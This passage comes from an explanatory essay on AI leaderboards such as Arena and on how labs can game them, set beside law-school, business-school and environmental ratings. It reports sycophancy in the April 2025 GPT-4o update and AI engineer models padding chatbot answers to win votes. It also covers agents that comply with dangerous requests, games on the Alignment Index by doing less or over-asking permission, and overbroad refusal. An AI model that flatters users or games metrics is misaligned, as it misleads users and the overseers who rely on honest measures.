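Labs, or people acting for them, could also try to corrupt the voting. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, November 2026) measured how far several kinds of manipulation could move a model in the rankings, using a public set of more than 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. Each kind could raise a model by up to 15 or 20 places, and combining them could raise one by up to 45. Nearly every model tested could gain some places, and one kind of manipulation raised 23 of the 55 by more than ten.

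These results come from recorded votes, not from attacks on the live ranking. In the tests that added votes, Fleisig and colleagues allowed up to 10,000, about a tenth of the total. The same share of the votes in Arena's main text ranking in November 2026 would have been more than 900,000. Casting that many unnoticed would be much harder, although a new model with few votes would be easier to move. The study shows that such rankings are vulnerable, but not that any lab has exploited the weakness.

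### Signs to look for

Most forms of gaming leave some trace that outsiders can see. These traces are reason to investigate but seldom proof, because each has innocent explanations. For example, a school may expand its evening classes to meet demand, and a lab may test many variants of a model to find faults.

| Tactic | Number it changes | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Part-time or probationary places for low scorers | Median LSAT score | Many students join the full-time course in their second year |
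| Counting any job | Employment rate | A high overall rate but few graduates in legal work |
| Hiring graduates temporarily | Employment rate | Jobs paid for by the school that begin just before the count and end soon after |
| Timing faculty leave | Students per teacher | Far fewer professors teaching in the spring than in the autumn |
| Reporting false figures | Any figure the school supplies | Conflict with other records, such as a course directory |
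| Releasing the best of many variants | Arena score at launch | Many codenamed models before the release, and a score that falls as fresh votes arrive |
| Entering a special version | Arena score of the advertised model | A label such as "experimental", or answers unlike those of the released model |
| Manipulating votes | Arena rank | A sudden rise that other voters' choices do not support |

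## Testing what vote-seeking does to a model

Training a model on votes changes the product that customers use, whereas releasing the luckiest of 27 variants doesn't change any of them. The training may make the model more useful or only more pleasing, and its vote score will rise either way. To tell which happened, a researcher also has to measure something that voters' tastes don't affect, such as how many of the model's answers are correct.

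### Training on Arena's data

*The Leaderboard Illusion* includes a small experiment of this kind. The researchers trained three copies of a base model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in the same way, but on different mixtures of data. Samples from Arena contests made up 0% of the first mixture, 30% of the second and 70% of the third. The rest came from a private collection of exercises in mathematics, coding, following instructions and several languages.

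Each copy then answered 500 difficult prompts from ArenaHard, a test that Arena's team built from visitors' requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged each answer against one from Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size. The researchers also gave the copies MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Correct answers on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
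| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, a gain of about 200 points against this opponent by the Bradley-Terry formula. Scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge, did not improve. The paper calls the MMLU results a slight decline, but there is no steady trend, because the copy with the most Arena data scored higher than the copy with 30%.

Arena objected that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge instead of human voters, so the result may not apply to Arena itself. The researchers had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings have a reported 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but that correlation may not hold for a model trained on Arena data.

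The experiment has other limits. The researchers trained only one copy on each mixture and didn't tune the training settings, so they consider the gain a lower bound. Part of the gain may be real improvement, since ArenaHard's prompts come from people who wanted help, and the first copy may have had little practice with such requests. MMLU is also a poor test for the harm people worry about. A short round of post-training can easily change whether a model admits uncertainty or agrees with a user's mistake, and the researchers measured neither.

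Repeated prompts give labs a less useful way to win votes. In Cohere's records of Arena prompts, 7.3% of those from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports 205 versions of the question of how many r's are in "strawberry" among about 136,000 Arena votes. A model can learn that answer without getting better at counting letters.

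### What wins a vote

Length is the most obvious advantage. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran their own blind contests online and at a research conference. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. That share was 57% when the longer answer was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

Formatting and vocabulary matter too. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, and measured each feature in standard deviations of the difference between two answers. One standard deviation more bold text went with 19% higher odds of winning in an analysis of formatting alone, and 11% after also accounting for length and language. More varied vocabulary went with 17% higher odds. These effects are modest. With 11% higher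 odds, the bolder answer wins an otherwise even contest about 53% of the time.

Cheerfulness had a larger effect. Arena used an AI model to classify the tone of answers and found that very positive ones beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Some of this may be because better models are also more cheerful. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them for fun.

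Voters can also miss mistakes. Huang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, who found that people notice fewer errors in confident answers. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. A lab that wants votes quickly can therefore use post-training to make answers longer, warmer and more confident, which is easier than making its model more accurate.

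Style probably matters most when the answers differ little in other ways. Jung and colleagues found more than 1,000 Arena prompts that were only greetings, such as "hi there". Users still picked a winner in 79% of these contests. Jung and colleagues attribute this to arbitrary choices, which would add noise without favouring any model, but a slightly friendlier greeting might have won some of the votes.

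### How Arena corrects for style

Arena's correction, called style control, dates from August 2024, when LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, published it. As Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, it adds differences in style to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(A \text{ beats } B)}{\Pr(B \text{ beats } A)} = R_A - R_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4$$

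The four $z$ terms are the differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists. Each $\gamma$ is the effect of the corresponding difference on the vote. Arena divides each difference by the two answers' total, so 520 words against 500 gives 0.02, while 40 words against 20 gives 0.33. It then puts the four features on a common scale.

Arena estimates the models' qualities and the effects of style together, which is possible because each model's answers vary in style. If models tend to win more often with their longer answers, Arena attributes that difference to length and not to the models.

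Suppose model A beats model B in 58% of contests, which is 0.32 in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A usually writes longer answers, and length accounts for 0.20 of the 0.32. That leaves 0.12, and

$$\frac{e^{0.12}}{1 + e^{0.12}} \approx 0.53$$

If the answers were equally long, A would be expected to win only 53% of contests, and its lead would shrink from 56 points to 21. Arena estimated in 2024 that one standard deviation of extra length adds 0.249 to the log-odds of winning, so A's answers would have to be about 0.8 standard deviations longer to account for the 35-point difference. The effect of length was about eight times as large as the next largest effect.

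In the first ranking corrected for style, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. According to Huang and colleagues, style control has been Arena's default since May 2025. Arena stopped applying it to the web search ranking that August, after noticing that style affected votes differently there.

### What the correction misses

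Style control can overcorrect. A maths answer that shows each step is longer than one that gives only the result, and it may also be better. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their votes whether people were responding to style or to quality, and say they want to run randomized trials.

It can also subtract too little, because it only corrects for the features it includes. When Arena tried correcting for emoji and tone as well, Grok-3 dropped in the ranking, as did the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had customized for human preference. Claude 3.7, which writes more neutrally, rose. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that also corrects for loading time, since people may prefer a fast answer.

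Correcting a ranking for style can't reveal false statements that voters believed, so it is unsurprising that corrected rankings don't seem to measure capability any better. Zilinskas and colleagues corrected the French ranking for formatting, length and language. This moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, but comparisons with other tests didn't show that the new order was closer to the models' abilities. In Huang and colleagues' contests, scores on capability tests correlated at 0.73 with uncorrected vote ratings and 0.72 with corrected ones.

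*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) estimated which answer an AI judge would prefer if both were the same length. This adjustment raised the correlation between the judge's ranking and Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. Because Arena's ranking comes from human votes, the result suggests that the AI judge favoured longer answers more than people did, but it cannot show whether people were wrong to favour them.

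Even if style control doesn't make Arena's scores a better measure of ability, it still gives labs less reason to pad their answers, because it subtracts the usual benefit of length.

### Retraining models on their own votes

*RSI Arena* comes closer than the ArenaHard experiment to showing what votes do to a model, because it used human voters before and after the training. Ten AI models acted as engineers. In the first stage, each spent up to six days turning the same unfinished NVIDIA model into a chatbot. People then compared the ten chatbots in blind contests. In the second stage, each engineer received its chatbot's 213 to 276 contests, with the votes, and had three more days to improve the chatbot. The instructions didn't mention safety.

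Huang and colleagues measured every chatbot against NVIDIA's finished version, which stayed the same. After correction for style, eight of the ten moved up relative to it, and the median gain was 28 points, which would raise a 50% win rate to 54%. The chatbots hardly improved on 12 capability tests, where the median gain was 2% of the gap between the unfinished model and NVIDIA's finished one. The chatbots that gained more votes did not tend to gain more on the tests.

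| AI model that did the training | Change in vote rating | Change on capability tests | Median answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +172 points | +4 | from 61 to 508 tokens |
| Step 5 Preview | +98 points | +1 | from 326 to 322 tokens |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | +68 points | −18 | longer |
| GPT-6 Astra | +6 points | +11 | from 519 to 305 tokens |

One AI engineer decided that length was "the only lever" on votes, so it changed its chatbot's instructions and training examples to produce longer answers. But people sometimes needed a longer answer. The chatbot that DeepSeek's model trained had often replied in a sentence or two, and its rating rose by 172 points even after correcting for length. Length doesn't explain every gain, since Step's chatbot gained 98 points without writing more.

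The capability tests can mislead as well. Most of the drop for MiniMax's chatbot came from answers that no longer ended in the format the scoring program needed, a change users may not have cared about. On one test, 1,435 of its 1,584 answers lacked the required last line, compared with 80 before.

Safety changed in both directions. On a test of how much useful help a chatbot gives with harmful requests, where lower is safer, MiniMax's chatbot rose from 2.6 to 24.5 and DeepSeek's fell from 12.2 to 1.2. On a test of honesty under pressure to lie, six of the ten chatbots improved. Training on votes therefore didn't consistently make these chatbots less safe, but it was impossible to tell from a chatbot's rise in votes whether it had become less safe.

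The experiment had no comparison group that trained for three more days without seeing votes, so some changes might have happened anyway, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. Each AI engineer also had only one attempt, so a repeat could turn out differently.

### When preference and accuracy agree

Votes contain information about ability. In the first stage of *RSI Arena*, chatbots with better test scores usually pleased people more (a correlation of 0.73). The correlation was strong for a test of scientific coding (0.82) but close to zero for one of competition mathematics (0.10). The chatbot with the best mathematics score finished eighth of ten with voters, partly because it used up its space on hidden reasoning and then gave a short or forced answer.

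After the second stage, the measured correlation between capability scores and corrected vote ratings was 0.30, down from 0.72. Goodhart's law predicts a fall like this once people's votes become a target, but ten chatbots are too few to rule out chance.

Experts often agree with ordinary voters. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of models that search the web, had three experts judge 100 contests. When neither the experts nor the user declared a tie, they chose the same winner 68% of the time, while guessing would have given 50%. This shows that users weren't voting at random, but the experts could have shared the users' tastes or missed the same errors. The study treats a vote as a personal preference, not as a sign of the correct answer.

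AI judges look less reliable. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with measures of safety, world knowledge or instruction following, and that the judges put style ahead of factual accuracy. This weakens the evidence from the ArenaHard experiment, which used GPT-4o as its judge, because the copies trained on Arena data may have learned a style that GPT-4o rated highly.

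Most of the evidence on sycophancy comes from studies of human feedback in general, not of Arena. Huang and colleagues summarize earlier studies in which people, and models trained to predict people's preferences, favoured flattery and jargon. They also cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback can teach a model to mislead. Arena votes are also human feedback, so training on them could have the same effects, but only if a lab gave them enough weight.

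### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that caused the model to flatter users, confirm their doubts, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began restoring an earlier version on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how this happened.

During post-training, OpenAI rates a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more answers that score well. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. It also thinks the model's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse in some cases.

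OpenAI's usual checks before release did not stop the update. Automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the checks included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a release.

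This case shows how approval can mislead a lab twice, first as a training signal and then as a reason to release the result. Like the law schools, OpenAI gave more weight to a convenient number than to a judgement that was harder to quantify. But the number came from ChatGPT's own users, and OpenAI doesn't name Arena or any other public ranking as a cause, so the update isn't evidence that a ranking changed a model.

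Even the role of the thumbs-up data is uncertain, since OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. In an earlier statement, which a user quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on OpenAI's forum, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. People press the button just after reading an answer, before they have acted on it and seen whether it was good advice.

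### The case for pleasing users

A lab may be right to train its model to win votes. LMArena argued that understanding what people prefer is a critical part of evaluating systems built for people to use. Many requests, such as one for a birthday poem or a gentler version of an angry email, have no correct answer, and the person who asked is the best judge. Readers also benefit from a clear layout and a friendly tone.

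Votes can reveal faults that fixed tests miss. In *RSI Arena*, the AI engineers used them to find incomplete answers, needless refusals and repetition. Singh and colleagues, who wrote the critical paper *The Leaderboard Illusion*, partly agree. They write in their conference slides that large-scale evaluation by users can provide a valuable signal if it is done right.

Arena goes further and says that any large rise in a model's score must come from large improvements to the model. The evidence on length and tone makes that hard to accept, unless every change that people like counts as an improvement. The defence is strongest where voters can judge the answer for themselves and much weaker for medical questions, where a voter may prefer a reassuring answer without being able to tell that it is wrong.

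### A before-and-after test

A lab could settle much of this by training two copies of the same model, one on Arena votes and the other on answers that experts had checked. If both copies were trained on the same prompts for the same length of time, any differences between them afterwards would have to come from the training data or from chance. Repeating the training several times would show how much is due to chance.

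The lab would then collect four results for each copy:

- how often it beats an unchanged reference model in blind votes;
- how many difficult factual questions it answers correctly;
- how often it agrees with a user who states a mistaken belief;
- how often it helps with harmful requests or refuses harmless ones.

All the votes should come from the same weeks. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports that people's standards for AI answers are rising, so a model that hasn't changed could look worse in later votes.

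Suppose the copy trained on votes beats the reference model 56% of the time and the other copy beats it 52% of the time, with 2,000 votes for each. The vote-trained copy answers 78% of 1,000 factual questions correctly and agrees with 20% of 1,000 mistaken beliefs, compared with 81% and 12% for the other copy. The margin of error is about 3 percentage points for the differences in votes and agreement, and 3.5 for the difference in accuracy. The lab could conclude that training on votes had made the model more popular and more sycophantic, but it would need more factual questions to tell whether accuracy had suffered.

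Researchers could show a second group of voters the same answers with the factual errors marked. If the copy trained on votes then lost its lead, the first group had preferred it partly because they missed its mistakes. If it kept its lead, the first group probably liked something about its answers that was still appealing despite the errors.

Outsiders can't train a lab's model, but they can study how new models changed after May 2025, when style control became Arena's default and extra length began to earn less. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found that the effects of style on votes were fairly stable from April to July of that year. Voters' tastes had apparently not changed much, only the reward for satisfying them. A researcher could send the same prompts to models released before and after the switch, and compare labs that had tested many variants on Arena with labs that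 had tested few:

$$\text{effect} = (L_{\text{many, after}} - L_{\text{many, before}}) - (L_{\text{few, after}} - L_{\text{few, before}})$$

Here $L$ is the average length of the answers. If it fell from 600 to 480 words at the first group of labs and from 500 to 475 at the second, the estimated effect is a cut of 95 words. As with the OpenRouter figures, the subtraction removes any trend common to both groups, but the first group might have had another reason to shorten its answers, such as the cost of computing.

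Sending the prompts directly also avoids a problem with Arena's records. Arena launched a new interface on 27 May 2025, close to the change in the default, and follow-up votes collected through it shifted some models' scores. For models that are no longer available, the researcher would have to use conversations that Arena has published, and should keep only the first vote in each. The researcher could then check the same answers for accuracy. If the shorter answers contained as many correct facts as the earlier ones, the missing words were mostly padding.

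## Adding other rankings

Law schools had no second ranking to offset the influence of U.S. News. Additional rankings might weaken the influence of the first one, and they might reward conduct that existing rankings don't measure, such as publishing safety information or not cheating on a task. Most of the evidence for both ideas comes from outside AI, in studies of business schools and polluting companies.

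### Business schools and their many rankings

In *Strength in Numbers?*, Sauder and Espeland (2006) made the main case for having several rankings. They compared law schools with business schools, whose managers watched at least five rankings, and argued that no single ranking influenced business schools as much as U.S. News influenced law schools.

The business school rankings disagreed because their publishers measured different things. In the early 2000s, for example, *BusinessWeek* relied mainly on surveys of students and recruiters, while the *Financial Times* weighted graduates' salaries heavily.

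When rankings disagree, a dean can more easily explain a fall. Suppose a business school drops from 18th to 27th in one ranking but stays 20th in another. The dean can tell the trustees that the school has hardly changed and cite the second ranking as support. A law school dean could have said the same thing, but the trustees knew only one ranking, so they would have had only the dean's word against it.

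Disagreement between rankings also helps a school keep a specialty. A school that trains managers for local factories will probably do badly on a list based on salaries, because banks and consultancies pay more. It may do well on a list based on recruiters' opinions if they think highly of its graduates. If the salary list were the only one, the dean would have a reason to push more graduates into banking.

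Comparing two fields can't settle whether the number of rankings made the difference, because the fields also differ in other ways. Many business schools earn money from courses for executives, so they depend less on attracting full-time students. Their applicants have usually worked for some years and may know better what they want. Differences among business schools could also be the reason there are several rankings, since no single list would satisfy readers and more publishers would have reason to produce their own.

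A stronger test would track applications to business schools as new rankings appeared. The *Financial Times* started ranking MBA programmes in 1999 and *The Wall Street Journal* in 2001. If extra rankings weaken the influence of existing ones, business school applications should have followed the U.S. News rankings less closely after those dates, while law school applications followed them as closely as before.

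Managers may still have to think about rankings when there are several of them. In *The Rankings Game*, Corley and Gioia interviewed senior managers at the top 50 American business schools, who mostly described the rankings as a game. The study appeared in 2000, when business schools had fewer rankings than Sauder and Espeland later counted, so it is only weak evidence against their argument.

Business schools can at least opt out of some rankings. According to *How Business Schools Fuel Our Addiction to Rankings* (Byrne, 2024), most business schools in the United States don't cooperate with the *Financial Times* ranking of master's degrees in management, and several have stopped participating in *Fortune*'s MBA ranking. A school that quits one ranking can still appear in others.

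A school that leaves a ranking may not lose applicants. *3 things your school should do to perform best across rankings* (Moos, 2026) describes a study that measured interest in each school using records of where people sent their scores on the GMAT admission test. *In the Rankings Game, B-Schools Can Lose by Gaining, Gain by Losing* (Poets&Quants, 2026) reports that prospective students didn't necessarily think less of a school because it was absent from a ranking. For a little-known school, appearing on a list could draw attention to its weaknesses.

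### Advertising the best result

Disagreement among rankings protects deans, but it can also mislead applicants, because schools choose which results to advertise. Luca and Smith (2015), in *Strategic disclosure*, checked which rankings 240 MBA programmes displayed on their websites. Mid-ranked schools were the most likely to display their rankings, and top schools were the least likely. A famous school gains little by mentioning its rank and may look insecure.

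Schools that ranked poorly in U.S. News were more likely to display a certification from the Princeton Review, a test-preparation company. Luca and Smith concluded that schools treated the two as substitutes. Most schools that displayed a ranking made it less precise in a way that flattered them. For example, a school in 43rd place could call itself a top-50 school.

Some of this selection would happen by chance even if all the schools were equally good. Take ten equal schools and five independent rankings. Each school has a one-in-ten chance of leading any given ranking, so

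$$\Pr(\text{a school leads at least one ranking}) = 1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$$

On average, about four of the ten schools could truthfully advertise a first place, and eight a place in the top three. A school's average place across the five rankings would be 5.5, but its best place would average 2.2. An applicant who sees only each school's best result would think that almost all of them ranked near the top.

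Real rankings overlap, so fewer schools come first in any of them. If two of the five rankings always agreed, each school's chance of leading at least one would fall to 34%, and if all five agreed, it would fall to 10%. A clearly superior school would also take most of the first places. But the chance could rise to 50% if the publishers measured such different things that no school ever led two lists.

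The rankings that give managers the most freedom therefore also give advertisers the most choice. Applicants can protect themselves by looking up the rankings a school left out. Luca and Smith studied what schools displayed, so their results don't show how many applicants do this.

### Whether AI leaderboards have had either effect

AI labs have many more rankings to choose from than business schools did. If ten equally good labs competed on twenty independent leaderboards, each lab would have an 88% chance of leading at least one.

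The leaderboards do disagree. In April 2026 The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter that tracks test scores, put one version of Claude Opus 4.7 in 13th place out of 1,064 entries on a combined ranking. The same version was second of 367 on one of the underlying tests and third on two others. Three of the twelve entries above it on the combined ranking were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at different settings, which explains some of the difference. Anthropic could still have truthfully advertised the model as second, third or 13th.

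A single leaderboard can also have more than one kind of winner. On 13 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led Arena's agent ranking with a score of 12.19% at $1.78 per task, ahead of GPT 5.6 Sol with 10.86% at $1.38. Arena marked both as "Pareto optimal", meaning no other model did better for the same price or less. On the same list, GPT-5.5 in one setting scored 7.73% at $0.74. A lab with a cheap model can therefore point to its place on the price chart, much as the school near the factories can point to its recruiters.

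Labs can choose which rankings to advertise, but it is harder to show that they leave out the unflattering ones. Google advertised a first place on Arena and Meta advertised a second place, but a lab that published every result would have mentioned those too. A researcher could compare the ranks mentioned in each launch announcement with all the other ranks the model held that day. If the advertised ranks averaged second place and the omitted ones averaged eighth, the lab was choosing the flattering ones.

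There is even less evidence that having many leaderboards has weakened Arena's influence on labs. OpenAI is popular without a model near the top of Arena's text ranking, and Raman and colleagues found differences between labs. Both facts could mean that labs are free to set their own priorities, but they could also mean that customers judge models for themselves and mostly ignore leaderboards. A manager's account of defending a model that had dropped on Arena by citing its results on other leaderboards would be better evidence.

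Arena's twenty lists are a poor substitute for twenty separate rankings. Many of them rely on votes from visitors to the same website, so a taste shared by those visitors could affect several lists. A ranking based on other people's votes, or on something other than votes, is more likely to reveal a fault that Arena's visitors miss.

### How a second ranking can make things worse

A new ranking changes what labs work on only if people act on it, and its effect depends on where its influence comes from. Suppose a lab divides 100 units of effort among three qualities, A, B and C, which users value equally. As in the earlier two-quality example, each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. Without rankings, the lab would do best to split its effort equally.

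Suppose a ranking doubles the reward for A, and someone later adds a ranking of B, but nobody ranks C. If customers split the attention they once gave the first ranking between the two, the rewards for A and B are each 1.5 times normal. If the second ranking attracts new attention, both rewards are twice normal.

| Rankings | Quality A | Quality B | Quality C | Total value to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
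| A only | +41% | −29% | −29% | −5.7% |
| A and B, sharing the same attention | +11% | +11% | −26% | −1.5% |
| A and B, each with its own attention | +15% | +15% | −42% | −3.8% |

The second ranking helps users overall in both cases, but in the last row C does worse than it did under a single ranking. A lab watching two leaderboards has less time for work that neither measures. The choice of what to rank therefore matters more than the number of rankings. If a second preference leaderboard rewarded the same friendly answers as Arena, it would only strengthen the incentive to produce them.

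### Rating companies on their conduct

Some people who create rankings want organizations to react. The law professor Russell Korobkin considered this possibility in *Harnessing the Positive Power of Rankings* (2006). If schools will pursue whatever a ranking measures, its publisher can use it to encourage worthwhile goals.

The best evidence on this approach comes from environmental ratings. The agency KLD rated companies' environmental records for investors who wanted to avoid irresponsible firms. *How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) found that firms with poor ratings later reduced their toxic emissions more than firms with good ratings or none, according to a summary in Chicago Booth's *One way to tame polluters*.

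Chatterji and Toffel avoid a common problem by measuring toxic emissions, which are separate from the rating. Later ratings alone could not have shown whether factories had become cleaner or had only improved their paperwork. Companies report their own emissions to the government, so some could have improved the figures without polluting less, but false reports carry legal risks.

Part of the improvement could still be due to chance, since a cleaner year often follows an unusually dirty one. Chatterji and Toffel could partly address this because KLD expanded the range of companies it rated, which gave them a natural experiment with something close to a comparison group. An earlier version of their paper, *Shamed and Able* (2007), covered more than 650 firms and found the largest improvements among poorly rated firms that could improve cheaply.

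The pressure can also spread to other companies. Sharkey and Bromley (2015) found that rated manufacturers cut their emissions further when KLD rated more of their peers, and that some effects reached firms KLD had not rated. A manager may want to avoid looking worse than a competitor, or may expect a rating soon.

Good ratings may have the opposite effect. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) describes a study of KLD's first ratings, from the early 1990s, which found that favourably rated companies did worse afterwards. This is compatible with Chatterji and Toffel's finding, since the same ratings could shame some companies and lead others to relax. But a ranking's total effect on conduct could then be smaller than the improvement among poorly rated companies suggests.

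KLD's criticism was also more accurate than its praise. In *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, Chatterji, Levine and Toffel found that KLD's lists of environmental "concerns" summarized companies' past records fairly well and slightly predicted later pollution and violations. Its lists of "strengths" did not accurately predict either. Investors who rewarded strengths might have been paying for things that did little to reduce pollution.

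AI labs may respond in the same way if somebody they depend on cares about the rating and improving it costs little. A poor grade alone is more likely to get a lab to publish a document it already has than to delay a profitable model for longer testing, because the delay would cost much more.

### Three editions of the Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they disclose about their main AI models. Researchers at Stanford and other universities award up to 100 points for information about how a company builds a model, how the model works and how people use it. They scored ten companies in the first edition, from October 2023. The highest scores ranged from 47 to 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

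The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 41 in December 2025. The scores published by Stanford CRFM in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* include nine companies that appeared in both of the later editions:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | not scored | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | not scored | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
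| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | not scored | 55 | 18 |

At first the index seems to have had the effect that Chatterji and Toffel would predict. All eight companies that appeared in both of the first two editions improved. The four with the lowest scores in 2023 gained 25 points on average, about twice as much as the other four.

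But the researchers had changed how they collected the information. In 2023 they searched for public documents themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, which could include things the companies had never published. On average, each company disclosed new information about roughly 17 of the 100 items. Companies did respond to the index, since answering its questionnaire made new information public, but this doesn't show that they changed how they built or tested their models.

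Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that companies then became less transparent. The 17-point fall in the average score exaggerates the decline, because four of the 13 companies in the 2025 edition were new to the index and averaged only about 22. The average for the nine companies in the table fell six points, from 55 to 49.

The researchers also introduced new indicators in 2025 and made several existing ones stricter, so a company that disclosed the same information in both years could have lost points. But these changes applied to every company and can't easily explain why Meta lost 29 points while Anthropic lost five. Meta's fall relative to the others is better evidence than its fall in points that its disclosure changed.

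Taking part can also affect a company's score. In 2025, seven companies submitted reports and the researchers prepared reports for the other six, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The seven averaged 54 points and the six averaged 25. Companies with more to disclose may have been more willing to take part, so submitting a report may not explain the whole difference. Mistral submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, which may account for part of its 37-point fall.

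A company could game this index by documenting one model thoroughly and saying little about the models most of its customers use. It could also raise its score by describing weak safety practices at length, since the index measures disclosure. The researchers also have to guard their own independence. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) discloses that one of them took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalized the scores.

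### The AI Safety Index and company policies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which independent experts give companies school grades. It covers matters such as risk assessment, safety plans and how a company governs itself. Most companies' grades rose over the first three editions:

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
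|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |
| Zhipu AI | D | F | D |

Like the transparency scores, these grades are hard to compare over time. The institute used 42 indicators in the first edition, 33 in the second and 35 in the third, and the panel of experts also changed. Zhipu, a Chinese company now called Z.ai, fell two grades in seven months and then regained them in five. The changes in the panel and the indicators could explain this as much as any change at the company.

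Meta's rise from F to D shows how hard it is to tell whether the index caused a company to adopt a policy. In February 2025, two months after the first grades came out, Meta published a framework for managing the risks of its most capable models, and xAI published a draft of its own. The index rewards this kind of document. But at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, both companies had promised to publish one before the next summit in February 2025. They met that deadline, and probably would have done so without the index.

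A researcher could look for policies that an index asked for and no law or earlier promise required. If a company adopted the index's wording soon after losing points for lacking such a policy, that would suggest the index influenced it. Minutes or testimony showing that someone at the company brought up the grade would be stronger evidence. Neither index's scores alone can show that the index led a company to adopt a policy.

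### Arena's rankings of agents' conduct

Arena's Alignment Index, introduced on 8 October 2026, counts failures by AI agents, such as unauthorized actions, in real working sessions. Because the sessions are real, a model can't earn a good score by behaving well only when it detects a test.

An agent could improve its score by doing less. Suppose one agent completes 80 of 100 tasks and takes four unauthorized actions, while another completes 40 and takes two. The second takes half as many unauthorized actions per session but the same number per completed task. An agent that constantly asks for permission could also look safer while wasting the user's time. Readers should therefore check whether a model that rises in the Alignment Index also keeps its place in Arena's ranking for completing tasks.

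An earlier Arena measure had the opposite weakness. Until 30 September 2026, its steerability score recorded only whether an agent fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. When Arena changed the score, it explained that agents that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, and that agents earned no credit for getting things right the first time. A lab could have raised its score by making its agent careless but good at fixing mistakes when corrected. Arena now judges every turn it can, so avoiding mistakes counts too.

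On 3 December Arena added a ranking of how often agents comply with dangerous requests. *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), describes the test. Arena chose 735 requests involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy from 180,000 real conversations. It gave each request five times to each of 15 models with downloadable weights, inside an isolated system with no internet connection. Other AI models then judged whether the agent had helped.

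The agents complied in about 15% of runs. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small complied in 3.6% and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash in 44.2%. MiniMax's model complied with 68.3% of the requests at least once in five attempts. If it had been equally likely to comply with every request, that figure would have been about 95%, so it must have reliably refused some requests and been much more willing to help with others.

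An obvious way for a lab to improve its score is to train the model to refuse the kinds of requests it currently accepts. This is a real improvement if the model learns to recognize fraud, but if it learns to refuse anything that mentions a bank account, it will also refuse honest users, and a test of only dangerous requests won't reveal the problem. The score needs a companion test with similar but harmless requests.

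Models that wrote a reply before using any tools complied in 2.1% of runs, while those that used a tool immediately complied in 26.9%. The models that wrote first may already have been inclined to refuse. If a lab made its agent always begin with a sentence of text, that would help only if writing the sentence made the agent reconsider.

Arena called the ranking a preview and has not yet tested closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini this way. The results therefore can't show whether the labs at the top of its text ranking do better or worse on safety.

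### Gray Swan's cheating tracker

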